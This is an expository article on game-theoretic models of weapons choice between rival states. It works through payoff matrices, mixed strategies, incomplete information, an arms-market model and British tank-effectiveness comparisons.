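# Game-theoretic models of two rival states choosing which weapons to build without knowing each other's intentions

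## What a payoff matrix says about a choice of weapons

Game-theoretic models of weapons choice describe mathematically a rivalry between two states that must each decide what to build before knowing what the other will build. The choice is between platforms, which are major weapon systems such as ships, aircraft and tanks that carry other weapons or sensors. A platform takes years to design and build, and its usefulness depends on what the rival has built in the meantime. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents this situation as a table of numbers from which one can work out what each side should do.

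Game theory goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Students of war quickly took it up. According to the political scientist Zagare in *Game Theory*, almost all the early applications to security treated conflicts between states as zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Towards the end of the 1950s, largely because of the economist Thomas Schelling, it became usual to allow for mixed motives. Two rivals may each want the upper hand, for example, while both want to avoid a ruinous expense. Researchers still use both kinds of model to study weapons choice.

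A planner could choose weapons without game theory by estimating how likely the rival is to make each choice, such as building bombers, and picking whatever does best on average against those estimates. Daniel Ellsberg and Glenn Snyder, two American writers on nuclear deterrence, used roughly this method in 1961. The mathematics behind it had been available for centuries, as O'Neill (1990) notes in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*. The founders of game theory developed new mathematics so that they could deduce the probabilities of an adversary's moves from the structure of the conflict instead of assuming them.

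### An invented example

A game consists of players, a set of options for each player, an outcome for every combination of options, and the players' preferences over those outcomes. *Game Theory*, a textbook (Bonanno, 2015), illustrates the role of preferences with a television show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a pot of money. A greedy contestant has good reason to steal, while a fair-minded one facing the same prizes has good reason to split. Similarly, to turn a list of which fleets would face each other into a game, the modeller must add payoffs, the numbers that express what each outcome is worth to each side. The resulting table is a payoff matrix.

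Two states, Row and Column, compete for influence over a stretch of sea. Row can build submarines or frigates, and Column can build bombers or submarine-hunting patrol aircraft. Each cell of the payoff matrix gives an invented figure for Row's percentage share of the influence, and Column gets the rest.

| | Column builds bombers | Column builds patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| **Row builds submarines** | 60 | 40 |
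| **Row builds frigates** | 30 | 70 |

The two shares always add up to 100, so this is a constant-sum game. If we subtract 50 from each side's payoff in every cell, the payoffs add up to zero and the choice stays the same, so the methods for zero-sum games also apply here.

Suppose each state settles on one platform and guards against its worst outcome. Row gets at least 40 if it builds submarines, whatever Column does, but might get only 30 with frigates. The best share Row can guarantee is therefore 40. Column can limit Row to 60 by building bombers, while patrol aircraft might let Row get 70, so 60 is the lowest cap Column can put on Row's share.

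The guarantee can never be higher than the ceiling, and in some matrices the two are equal. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, give the example of a matrix with 2 and 3 in its first row and 1 and 0 in its second. The 2 is the lowest number in its row and the highest in its column. Such a cell is called a saddle point. It is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. If a weapons matrix has a saddle point, secrecy hardly matters, because each side can announce its choice without losing anything.

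The invented matrix has no saddle point, because 40 and 60 are not equal. In every cell, one of the two states would have done better with a different weapon. If Row builds submarines and Column builds bombers, Column would rather have built patrol aircraft. Against patrol aircraft, Row would rather have frigates. Against frigates, Column would go back to bombers, and against bombers, Row would return to submarines.

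### Choosing by chance

The way out is a mixed strategy, a rule that picks each option with a set probability. Let Row build submarines with probability p. Row's average share against bombers is 60p + 30(1 − p), which comes to 30 + 30p. Against patrol aircraft it is 40p + 70(1 − p), or 70 − 30p. The first figure rises with p and the second falls. Column will want whichever is lower, so Row does best where the two are equal:

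30 + 30p = 70 − 30p, and so p = 2/3.

Row's average share is then 50 whatever Column builds. Now let Column build bombers with probability q. Row's submarines average 40 + 20q and its frigates 70 − 40q. These are equal when q = 1/2, and Row's average is again 50. Row can guarantee itself an average of 50 and Column can hold it to 50, so the gap between 40 and 60 has closed. This average is called the value of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has such a value if the players can mix their options.

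When Column mixes half and half, Row gets 50 from either submarines or frigates, so it gains nothing by choosing odds of two to one over any others. But Column could exploit other odds. If Row built submarines with probability 0.9, Column could switch to patrol aircraft and hold Row to 43. Each side's probabilities leave the other with nothing to exploit, which is why they are calculated by making the *opponent* indifferent.

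The same steps work for any matrix with two rows and two columns and no saddle point. Write a and b for the numbers in the first row, c and d for those in the second. Column is indifferent when pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d, and Row is indifferent when qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d. Solving the two equations gives:

- probability of the first row: p = (d − c) / (a + d − b − c)
- probability of the first column: q = (d − b) / (a + d − b − c)
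- value of the game: (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

With 60, 40, 30 and 70, the denominator is 60, and the formulas correctly give 40/60, 30/60 and 3000/60. They do not apply when a saddle point exists. For the matrix with 2, 3, 1 and 0, they give an impossible probability of 3/2 for the first column and a game value of 1.5 instead of 2. The first step with any payoff matrix is therefore to check for a saddle point.

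### Amounts and rankings

In the invented matrix, 60 measures an amount twice as large as 30. In many models of arms competition, however, the numbers only rank outcomes. Zagare, for instance, sets out an arms race in which 4 stands for a state's best outcome and 1 for its worst, and 400 would serve as well as 4. Bonanno makes the same point with food. If Mexican food has a utility of 10 for Alice and Japanese food a utility of 5, we learn only that she prefers Mexican, and utilities of 100 and −25 would represent the same preference. Game theorists call numbers *ordinal* if they only rank outcomes and *cardinal* if the size of the differences between them also matters.

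Ranking the payoffs is enough to find dominance, where one option is better than another whatever the rival does, and to find a saddle point or any other equilibrium without randomising, because these only require checking which of two numbers is larger. Mixed strategies rest on averages, and the glossary entry *Ordinal Payoffs* (2005) states that they need cardinal payoffs. If we replace 70, 60, 40 and 30 in the example with the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, there is still no saddle point, but Row's probability of building submarines rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Column's probability happens to stay at 1/2. If we instead keep the original shares and raise only the 70 to 90, which leaves the ranking unchanged, Column's probability moves to 5/8 and the value of the game to 52.5. Advice to build submarines two times in three therefore depends on how accurately the payoffs were measured.

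Even real measurements may not be enough, because 50 is an average, and once the two states have built their weapons, Row's share will be 60, 40, 30 or 70. A government that dreads the 30 more than it would enjoy the 70 has no reason to treat the gamble as equal to a certain 50. Bonanno gives the example of a person whose satisfaction grows with the square root of her money. She prefers $28 for certain to an even chance of $10 or $50, although the gamble is worth $30 on average. For such a player, the payoffs have to be utilities that reflect her attitude to risk. A modeller who puts raw shares into the formulas assumes that both states care only about the average share.

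If that assumption fails, the game may well not be constant-sum, because two governments' utilities need not add up to the same total in every cell. This would matter because Nash proved that when a zero-sum game has several equilibria, each player gets the same payoff in all of them. The players can also pair any of their equilibrium strategies and still be in equilibrium. In other games, as Zagare shows, each side may prefer a different equilibrium, and the matrix alone may not be enough to tell which to expect.

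### Two things a state may not know

The statement that neither state knows the other's intentions is ambiguous. In the invented example, both governments know the entire matrix, including the rival's payoff in each cell. The only thing Row does not know is which column Column will pick. Game theorists represent this hidden move by having both players choose at once. The states need not choose on the same day, because the model treats choosing without information about the other's choice as equivalent to choosing simultaneously.

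In this example, keeping its programme secret is worth ten points on average to each state. If Column could see Row's shipyards before deciding, it would answer submarines with patrol aircraft and frigates with bombers, and Row could do no better than 40. If Row could see Column's factories before deciding, Row would get 60.

A state may also not know what its rival wants, or what weapons cost the rival to build. These unknown facts make up the rival's hidden type. The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, warned against confusing games of *imperfect* information, in which players are ignorant of moves, with games of *incomplete* information, in which they are ignorant of the rules or payoffs. He judged that theorists had almost entirely neglected the second kind, and he thought the reason was an endless regress of beliefs.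 If Row does not know Column's payoffs, its choice depends on what it believes them to be, but also on what it thinks Column believes about Row's payoffs, on what it thinks Column thinks about that belief, and so on.

Harsanyi cut the regress short with a device that is now standard. Before play begins, an imaginary lottery assigns each player a type, which fixes its payoffs and its beliefs. Each player learns only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. This turns the unknown payoffs into an unseen move by chance, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply again. The device also covers ignorance that does not at first appear to be about payoffs. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a side in a military engagement does not know how many firearms the enemy has. This can be described as ignorance of how much destruction a given tactic would cause or of which tactics the enemy can use,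 and he shows that either description reduces to ignorance of payoffs.

Suppose that, in the invented matrix, Column is one of two types. The first has factories so well suited to bombers that it will build them whatever Row does, and the second is tied to patrol aircraft in the same way. Let t be Row's probability that it faces the first type. Row's expected payoff is then 40 + 20t from submarines and 70 − 40t from frigates, so Row should build submarines if t is above 1/2 and frigates if it is below. The algebra is the same as for Column's mixed strategy, with t in place of q. Unlike q, however, t cannot be calculated from the matrix, so Row has to base it on intelligence reports, the rival's history or a guess. A hidden-type model therefore brings back some of the guesswork that the founders had tried to remove, but Row guesses only the rival's type and still deduces what each type would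 do.

Acting on private knowledge of this sort can also leave a player worse off. Karlin and Peres describe a zero-sum game in which a coin toss decides which of two matrices is in play. If neither player sees the coin, the row player can count on 2.5. If she alone sees it but has to move first, picking the better row each time reveals the toss. A rival who realises this holds her to 1.5, less than she would get by ignoring the coin.

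Models of weapons choice differ in what the payoffs stand for and in what is hidden. In the aircraft-and-ships model in *Game theoretical models of geopolitical processes. Part I* (Malafeyev, Redinskikh and Bogachev, 2023), the payoffs are shares of an arms market, and the unknown intention is only a hidden move. In other models, the payoffs stand for the worth of one design against another or a share of total military strength, or they only rank political outcomes. In some of the models that rank outcomes, the rival's motives are hidden. Game theory does not settle which of these is right, because what the players want is, as O'Neill puts it, at the modeller's discretion.

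## Payoffs as shares of an arms market

In the model that Malafeyev, Redinskikh and Bogachev published in April 2023, two rival states compete as manufacturers. State one chooses one type of aircraft to build, A1 or A2, and state two chooses one type of naval equipment, M1 or M2. Buyers will take 1,000 units in total. All four products have the same price and cost, so every sale is worth the same to the seller and the payoffs can be shares of the 1,000 sales.

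In a four-page conference paper, *The actor strategy in one geopolitical game*, Malafeyev, Redinskikh and colleagues (2023) take the same approach. They treat the production of special equipment by two "geopolitical actors" as a zero-sum game, list the options in a table and find the best strategy for each actor.

### From buyers' rankings to market shares

The buyers in the April 2023 model fall into four groups, which account for 5, 15, 35 and 45% of demand. Each group ranks the four products. When the two states have made their choices, one aircraft and one naval product are on sale, and each group buys only the one it ranks higher. In effect, the buyers vote between the two products, and the votes become market shares. The following rankings produce the payoff matrix in the paper:

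| Share of buyers | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | M2 | A2 | M1 | A1 |
| 15% | A2 | M1 | A1 | M2 |
| 35% | M1 | A1 | M2 | A2 |
| 45% | A1 | M2 | A2 | M1 |

Suppose state one builds A1 and state two builds M1. Only the 45% group ranks A1 above M1, so state one sells 450 units and state two sells 550. If state two builds M2 instead, everyone except the 5% group prefers A1, and state one's share jumps to 95%. A2 does well against M1, because only the 35% group prefers M1. Against M2 it does badly, because only the 15% group prefers A2. State one's percentage shares are therefore:

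| | State two builds M1 | State two builds M2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State one builds A1** | 45 | 95 |
| **State one builds A2** | 65 | 15 |

State two gets the rest in each cell, so the game is constant-sum.

The first table corrects the paper's ranking for the 5% group. The printed ranking puts both aircraft above both naval products, so the group would buy from state one in every case. State one's shares would then be 50 and 100 for A1, and 65 and 20 for A2. It would build A1 with a probability of about 0.47, and the value of the game would be about 57.9. But the paper's matrix contains 45, 95, 65 and 15, and only the ranking M2, A2, M1, A1 for this group gives those figures. The printed ranking is probably a slip, so the calculations below use the matrix.

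### A circle of preferences

M1 outsells A1 by 55 to 45, A2 outsells M1 by 65 to 35, M2 outsells A2 by 85 to 15, and A1 outsells M2 by 95 to 5. Each group of buyers has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority votes between pairs of options can produce this paradox.

The four rankings in the table follow the same circular order, M2, A2, M1, A1 and then back to M2, but start at different points. The 5% group starts at M2, the 15% group at A2, the 35% group at M1 and the 45% group at A1. For any two neighbours in the circle, all groups but one rank them in the same order. For example, every group ranks M2 above A2 except the 15% group, which starts at A2 and ranks M2 last, so M2 outsells A2 by 85 to 15.

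If each state could keep changing its choice in response to the other, they would never settle. When state one chooses A1, state two does best with M1. State one then does better by switching to A2, state two by switching to M2, and state one by returning to A1. Like the invented matrix with submarines and bombers, this one has no saddle point.

The rankings also show why a state cannot choose a product by comparing only those in its own range. Buyers choose between one aircraft and one naval product, never between the two aircraft, and A2 is the aircraft that sells well against M1. A survey that asked only about aircraft would lead state one to drop A2, because four-fifths of the buyers prefer A1.

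Voting theorists study almost the same game. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) describes the "Condorcet game", in which two players each pick a candidate and a player's payoff is the share of voters who prefer its candidate to the other's. The solution is a mixed strategy called a maximal lottery. If we draw a candidate from a maximal lottery, on average at least half of the voters prefer it to any given rival. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) says that Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965 and Fishburn first studied them in depth in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that they can be found efficiently by linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. The same method solves constant-sum games in which each state has many weapons to choose from.

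In the Condorcet game, both players choose from the same list, so neither has an advantage and the value is always one half. If both states could build any of the four products, each would build M1 with probability 0.6, A1 with 0.3 and A2 with 0.1, and would never build M2. Each would sell 500 units on average. Any advantage in the arms-market game therefore comes from how the model divides the products between the two states.

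### Choosing without seeing the rival's plan

Suppose neither state can see what the other has decided. If state one builds A1 with probability p, its average share is 65 − 20p against M1 and 15 + 80p against M2. Both equal 55 when p = 1/2. If state two builds M1 with probability q, state one averages 95 − 50q from A1 and 15 + 50q from A2. Both equal 55 when q = 0.8. So state one should choose between its two aircraft with equal probability, state two should build M1 with probability 0.8, and the value of the game is 55% of the market, or 550 units.

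When the rankings form a circle in this way, q, the probability that state two builds M1, equals the share of buyers who prefer aircraft A1 to aircraft A2, which is 80%. State two therefore strongly prefers M1 even though buyers are evenly divided between M1 and M2. The more buyers lean towards A1, the more state two has to guard against it, and M1 is the product that outsells A1. In the same way, p equals the share of buyers who prefer M2 to M1, which is 50%.

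Moderate errors in estimating the sizes of the groups cause moderate errors in the solution. Suppose the 45% group really makes up 40% of the market and the 15% group makes up 20%. Then p falls from 0.5 to 0.45, q falls from 0.8 to 0.75, and the value falls from 55 to 53.75. A mistake about a group's ranking can do more damage, since it may break the circle.

### What it is worth to see the rival's plan

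Now let state two find out which aircraft state one is building before it makes its own choice. It can build the same thing in either case, or it can let its choice depend on what it sees, so it has four strategies. State one's shares are:

| | M1 always | M2 always | M1 against A1, M2 against A2 | M2 against A1, M1 against A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 45 | 95 | 45 | 95 |
| **A2** | 65 | 15 | 15 | 65 |

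The 45 in the third column is the lowest number in its row and the highest in its column, so this larger matrix has a saddle point and neither state has any reason to randomise. State one builds A1, state two builds M1, and state one gets 45% of the market.

If state one can see the other's plan, it answers M1 with A2 and gets 65, or answers M2 with A1 and gets 95. State two knows this and builds M1, so state one gets 65. Seeing the rival's plan therefore gains either state ten percentage points, or 100 sales. The two gains are equal only because of these particular numbers. With the paper's printed rankings, state two would gain about 7.9 points and state one about 7.1.

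In Malafeyev, Redinskikh and Bogachev's matrices, state two gets an average of 45% of the market when neither side can see the other's plan, and 55% when it is informed. However, they write that the informed state gets 60%.

In a constant-sum game, information of this kind never harms the player who receives it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) derives this as a corollary of a more general result about zero-sum games. The intuition is that a player can always ignore what it learns. For example, state two could look at state one's factories and still build M1 with probability 0.8, which would keep state one's average at 55 or less.

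We can extend the model to secrets that leak only some of the time, as real ones often do. Let s be the probability that state two discovers which aircraft state one is building early enough to respond. If state one tosses a coin, it averages 55 when the secret holds. When the secret leaks, it gets 45 or 15, depending on the coin, for an average of 30. Its overall average is therefore 55 − 25s. If it builds A1 without tossing a coin, it gets at least 45 whether or not there is a leak, so the coin toss is better only if s is below 0.4. Above that, secrecy has no value because state one does just as well by announcing that it will build A1. A chance of discovery above 40% is plausible, since a ship or an aircraft takes years to build and the factories are hard to hide.

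### A guarantee that does not depend on the rival's intentions

An advantage of the model is that its payoffs are sales in the arms market, which could be counted. Many other military games lack this advantage. For example, Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, analysed the German defence against Russia in the Tannenberg campaign of 1914. Cantwell ranked the 24 combinations of four German and six Russian plans from worst to best for Germany, and used the ranks 1 to 24 as payoffs. In the solution, the Germans defend along the Vistula river with probability 0.923 and attack in the north with probability 0.077. These probabilities depend on treating the ranks as amounts, which a ranking cannot justify because it gives only the order of the outcomes.

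Because the game is constant-sum, it also has a single value.

The main attraction is that state one does not have to guess what state two intends. If it tosses a coin, it averages 55 whatever state two builds and whatever its reasons. This fits an old principle of military planning. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, explained that US doctrine told commanders to choose the plan that promised most given what the enemy was *capable* of doing. He saw a close analogy with von Neumann's theory of games and illustrated it with two battle decisions from the Second World War. Cantwell adds that the enemy's intentions must be among its capabilities, so a plan that allows for all its capabilities also allows for its intentions.

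Haywood thought game theory could also show how much risk a commander takes by acting on a guess about the enemy's intentions. In the arms market, for example, suppose state one's intelligence service reports that state two is building M1. If state one responds by building A2, it gets 65 when the report is right, ten points above the guaranteed average, and 15 when the report is wrong, 40 points below. State one should therefore build A2 only if it is more than 80% sure of the report.

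The guarantee holds whichever item state two chooses from a known list, but it depends on state one knowing what its rival can build and what buyers prefer. If state two could build a third type of ship that appealed to everyone, a coin toss between A1 and A2 would no longer secure 55.

### What a probability means for a single decision

State one can never get exactly 55% of the market from a single play of this game. If both states follow the solution, state one gets 45% with probability 0.4, 65% with probability 0.4, 95% with probability 0.1 and 15% with probability 0.1. The average of 55% is therefore a poor guide for a government choosing its main aircraft for the next thirty years, unless it cares only about expected sales.

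Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) point out in *Lecture 14*, notes for a Princeton course, that two players can rank three outcomes in opposite orders and still both prefer the middle one to an even chance of the other two. Similarly, two cautious governments might both prefer an agreed division of the market, with 55% for state one and 45% for state two, to a gamble on shares that range from 15 to 95%, but the model does not include that option.

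Each state may build only one type, so 0.8 cannot mean that 80% of state two's output is M1 and 20% is M2. If both states could build both types, and all four products were on sale together in sufficient numbers, each group would buy its first choice. State one would sell to the 15% group, which wants A2, and the 45% group, which wants A1, giving it 60% of the market instead of 55%.

A mixed strategy can be a blend under some conditions. *Interpretation of electoral mixed strategies* (Laslier, 2000) considers parties that campaign on a mixture of several policies. Each voter associates a party with just one policy, and the number of voters who associate it with a given policy is proportional to that policy's weight in the campaign. For this to work in the arms market, each buyer would have to consider only one aircraft and one naval product, and come across each type in proportion to how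 much of it the states made. That might happen if salesmen offered each customer a single model, but not if buyers could see everything on sale and pick what they liked best.

The value 0.8 must be a probability if it is not a production plan, and game theorists disagree about what such a probability means. In their notes, Osborne and Rubinstein discuss several interpretations and raise objections to each.

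The most literal interpretation of a mixed strategy is that the government deliberately uses a random device. Governments do sometimes randomise, for example when they choose which taxpayers to audit, but the notes point out that a tax authority wants taxpayers to know about the audits because it hopes to change their behaviour. In an equilibrium, a player gains nothing by randomising as long as its rival's behaviour stays the same. For example, if state two builds M1 with probability 0.8, state one gets an average of 55 whether it chooses A1, chooses A2 or tosses a coin to decide between them.

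One reason for state one to toss a coin is that state two might discover how it plans to decide, though not how the coin lands. Reny and Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* studies games in which each player thinks there is some chance that the opponent will find out its mixed strategy. If state two discovers that state one has settled on A1, it will hold state one to 45, and if it discovers A2, to 15. If it discovers that state one will toss a coin, state one still averages 55. Even a small chance of discovery therefore makes the coin toss strictly better than settling on either aircraft.

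This argument works only if the leak comes before state one makes its random choice. If state two learns which aircraft was chosen, randomising makes matters worse, as the earlier calculation with s showed. State one therefore has a reason to randomise if a spy might read its planning memo, but to build A1 if a satellite might photograph the finished factory. For weapons that take years to produce, the satellite is probably the greater concern.

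Haywood was also cautious about mixed strategies, which he thought raised more difficulties than the rest of the theory. He thought they might be most useful to commanders of small military organisations, probably because a small unit repeats similar decisions, such as which route a patrol should take, so its results can approach the average. Cantwell avoids the difficulty by treating the probabilities as a case for deception. He takes the small probability of a northern attack in 1914 to mean that the Germans would have gained by making the Russians believe one was coming, not that the German commander should have drawn lots.

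Another interpretation is that the probabilities are frequencies in a large population. If many pairs of states played the arms-market game, 80% of those in state two's position might build M1. This interpretation makes sense in biology, where the players can be animals that inherit their behaviour, but a rivalry between two particular states has no such population.

The probabilities might also reflect private circumstances that the model leaves out. State two's choice may depend on which shipyard has influence with the minister, which may look like chance to an outsider. Osborne and Rubinstein object in their notes that people usually have reasons for what they do, and do not let important decisions depend on irrelevant factors. They add that such an equilibrium would be fragile, because if a manager's decisions depend on what he has for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset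 the whole market. Anyone who relies on this interpretation should specify the private circumstances and show that they would generate the right probabilities. Osborne and Rubinstein say that modellers rarely do this.

Finally, the probabilities may describe beliefs. In that case, state two builds one type of ship, and 0.8 is state one's confidence that it will be M1. This interpretation fits the problem of unknown intentions better than the others, since it does not require anyone to toss a coin. But according to the notes, it also makes the theory's predictions weak, and the arms market is an example. If state one is 80% confident of M1, A1 and A2 are equally good choices for it, and if state two thinks A1 and A2 equally likely, M1 and M2 are equally good for it. Any of the four outcomes is therefore consistent with the equilibrium, so neither government can use it to decide what to build.

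### When one state's gain is not the other's loss

Malafeyev, Redinskikh and Bogachev assume equal prices and costs for all four products, and the solution depends heavily on this assumption. If each A2 sold earned state one only 70% as much as each A1, its payoffs from A2 would fall from 65 and 15 to 45.5 and 10.5, while state two's payoffs would stay the same. The two sides' payoffs would no longer add up to 100 in every cell, so the game would not be constant-sum.

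Surprisingly, state one still builds A1 with probability 1/2 in equilibrium, although its other aircraft has become much less profitable. The reason is that its probabilities have to make *state two* indifferent, and nothing has changed for state two. It is state two's behaviour that changes. To keep state one indifferent, q must now satisfy

95 − 50q = 10.5 + 35q, and so q = 84.5/85, or about 0.99.

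State two builds M1 almost every time instead of four times in five, and state one's average payoff falls from 55 to about 45.3.

The equilibrium is also very sensitive to A2's profit relative to A1's. If A2 earned less than about 69% as much as A1, state one would do better with A1 whatever state two built, because 65 × 0.69 is just under 45. In equilibrium, state one would then build A1 and state two would build M1, with no randomising. A difference of about one percentage point in A2's relative profit therefore decides whether state one should randomise or build A1 for certain. No government can forecast the profit on an aircraft it has not yet built that accurately.

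In the original game, building A1 with probability 0.5 was both state one's equilibrium strategy and the strategy that secured the highest average payoff against any opponent. With the lower profit on A2, the equilibrium probability is still 0.5 because it depends on the rival's payoffs, but state one now secures the highest average by building A1 with probability 0.41. A state that wants to avoid guessing about its rival should use 0.41, though the loss from using 0.5 instead is tiny in this case.

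The constant sum has a more basic problem. The paper states that the equipment is not exported, yet both states share a single pool of demand. Without exports, each state would sell only to its own armed forces, so a sale by one would take nothing from the other. The matrix makes sense only if the two states compete for customers in third countries and those customers regard aircraft and naval equipment as substitutes. Even then, the payoffs measure commercial success rather than security, since state one could sell 950 aircraft abroad and be no safer from state two. The payoffs are also not based on real arms-sales figures.

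Cantwell discusses a similar objection to zero-sum games in general. After the Gulf War of 1991, the allies claimed to have achieved all their war aims, while Saddam Hussein's government regarded its own survival as a victory. The two sides measured gains and losses on different scales. Cantwell thinks this matters more for strategy than for tactics, where one side's loss usually benefits the other directly. Choosing what a state should build for the coming decades is a strategic question.

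Without a constant sum, even the conclusion that secrecy pays can be wrong. Malafeyev and Vekovtsev (2024), in *Game theory in the case of a geopolitical operation between two persons*, give an example in which two agents prepare a joint operation. At least one of them must travel to a control centre to sign a document, or both get nothing. Each would rather stay behind and plan. Their net payoffs, in millions of dollars, are as follows, with agent 1's payoff first:

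| | Agent 2 signs | Agent 2 plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 signs** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 |
| **Agent 1 plans** | 18, 2 | 0, 0 |

If agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees the choice, agent 1 stays to plan. Agent 2 then goes to sign, because $2 million is better than nothing, and agent 1 gets $18 million. Agent 2 might threaten beforehand to stay regardless of what agent 1 does, but agent 1 has no reason to believe this, since carrying out the threat would cost agent 2 the $2 million. If agent 2 chooses first and agent 1 sees the choice, agent 2 stays to plan, agent 1 goes to sign, and each gets $8 million. Each agent therefore gets more by choosing first than by waiting to see what the other does.

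If neither agent can see the other's choice, the game has three equilibria: agent 1 plans while agent 2 signs, agent 2 plans while agent 1 signs, or each chooses at random with equal odds. In the random equilibrium, they average only $9 million and $4 million, because a quarter of the time both stay to plan and the operation fails. Unlike the arms-market game, this game has no single value.

In the arms market, state one loses ten points if state two can see its plan. In the joint operation, agent 1 gains and agent 2 loses when agent 2 can observe agent 1. Ignoring the information would not help agent 2, because agent 1 acts on the knowledge that agent 2 has it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues explain in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that this happens in games where the first mover has an advantage. They also prove that almost any game can be altered slightly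 so that more information harms a player, unless there are limits on which features of the game may change.

Two arms-producing states could easily be in such a game. Suppose the market could support only one expensive new product, so both states would lose money if both entered. Each would then want to commit first and make sure the other knew, and a state could lose by keeping its programme secret.

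## Payoffs as the worth of one design against another

Military analysts usually fill the matrix with estimates of how well each platform would perform in combat against each of the rival's, because sales figures do not show this. In their review of military uses of game theory, *Game Theory in defence applications*, Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2021) say that payoffs usually depend on the value of the targets, the value of the resources and the priority of the objectives. They found few applications to naval warfare, but one of the clearest games about weapon design concerns battleships.

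Hone (1984), in *Game Theory and Symmetrical Arms Competition*, modelled a naval race as a matrix game. As O'Neill describes it, each side could build ships that emphasised armour, firepower, speed or range. No ship could maximise all four, because armour, guns, engines and fuel compete for the same weight. Each type did well against some of the rival's choices and badly against others, as in scissors, paper, stone. The race was probably the battleship contest before 1914, which is what the article's subtitle, "The Dreadnought Race", usually means, although O'Neill places it between the two world wars.

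### High, medium and low

Hone graded each payoff only as high, medium or low, a method he took from Thomas Schelling. Schelling's 1964 account of it is probably the chapter "Assumptions about Enemy Behavior" in Quade's *Analysis for Military Decisions*, a collection of lectures from a course at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The lectures were meant for decision-makers rather than analysts, and coarse grades suit such readers. A naval officer may be confident that a heavily armoured ship would do well against a fast one without being able to say whether it would win 62% or 67% of the time.

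Coarse grades, however, can hide a state's reason to change its choice. In the invented matrix of submarines and frigates, Row's shares were 60 and 40 in the first row, and 30 and 70 in the second. If an analyst grades 70 as high, 60 and 40 as medium, and 30 as low, submarines against bombers becomes a saddle point. The analyst would advise Row to build submarines for certain and would see no reason for Column to abandon bombers, even though switching to patrol aircraft would cut Row's share from 60 to 40.

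Grades, like ranks, are too coarse to fix the probabilities in a mixed strategy. Suppose there are three types of ship. Firepower beats armour, armour beats speed, speed beats firepower, and two ships of the same type are evenly matched. If all three victories are worth the same amount, each state should build each type with probability 1/3, whatever that amount is. Now suppose armour beats speed by 40 points and the other two victories are worth 20 points each. An analyst might still grade all three victories as high, but each state should now build firepower with probability 1/2 and the other two types with probability 1/4 each. Firepower becomes more likely because it beats armour, which now gains more from beating speed.

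### Gun against armour

According to O'Neill, analysts for the British Army independently devised a similar grading method for a secret report in 1954, to find the best balance between gun and armour in a tank. The problem can be treated as a game because the best design depends on what the enemy builds. Extra armour is wasted if the enemy's gun can still get through it, and a bigger gun is wasted if a smaller one would have been enough.

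The Army Operational Research Group, which studied such questions for the British Army, had by then developed a more precise measure. *Assessment of Forms of Anti-Tank Defence* (Eccles and Knotoven, 1951) applied it to two British and two Soviet tanks. On this measure, an effectiveness of 1.3 means 10 British tanks are an even match for 13 Soviet ones.

To calculate it, they first worked out how much of the enemy tank the gun could penetrate, looking at the tank from every 15 degrees around it. They multiplied the chance of hitting those areas by the chance of attacking from that direction, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the gun's rate of fire. This gave the British tank's killing power, K₁. The same steps with the roles reversed gave the Soviet tank's killing power, K₂. The effectiveness of the British tank is

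E = √(K₁ / K₂).

The formula for E has a square root because a larger force has two advantages in this kind of battle. It has more guns firing, and it loses a smaller fraction of its strength with each tank destroyed. If A British tanks meet X Soviet ones, the two sides are evenly matched when K₁A² = K₂X², so X/A = √(K₁/K₂) = E. Doubling a tank's rate of fire therefore multiplies its worth by only about 1.4.

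At 600 yards, with the gunners aiming at the centre of the hull, the British tanks had the following effectiveness:

| | Against the JS-3 | Against the T-34/85 |
|---|---|---|
| **Centurion** | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| **Comet** | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The Centurion was rated more effective than the JS-3 because it fired 12 rounds a minute to the JS-3's 3. At equal rates of fire, its effectiveness would have been only about 0.65. The Centurion's gun could penetrate the shield around the JS-3's gun but not the front of its hull, and aiming at the most vulnerable area raised the Centurion's effectiveness from 1.3 to 1.9.

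Eccles and Knotoven's table can serve as a payoff matrix, although they did not treat the choice of tank as a game. Britain wants a high number and the Soviet Union wants a low one. The Centurion is better than the Comet against either Soviet tank, and the JS-3 is better than the T-34/85 against either British tank. The 1.3 in the top left corner is therefore a saddle point, and each state should build its heavier tank.

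This comparison is between single tanks, and a heavier tank usually costs more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Centurion costs 1.6 times as much as a Comet, that a JS-3 costs 1.6 times as much as a T-34/85, and that the two lighter tanks cost the same. If both states spend the same amount, Britain can buy 1.6 Comets for every JS-3, which raises the Comet's figure from 0.9 to 1.44. It can buy only one Centurion for every 1.6 T-34/85s, which lowers that figure from 2.3 to 1.44. The matrix becomes:

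| | Soviet Union builds the JS-3 | Soviet Union builds the T-34/85 |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain builds the Centurion** | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| **Britain builds the Comet** | 1.44 | 1.30 |

The game no longer has a saddle point. Britain does better with a tank from the opposite weight class to the Soviet one, while the Soviet Union does better by matching Britain's, so each has reason to hide its choice. This happens whenever both heavier tanks cost between about 1.44 and 1.77 times as much as the lighter ones. Secrecy can therefore become useful in a game where it was pointless, even if the tanks themselves stay the same.

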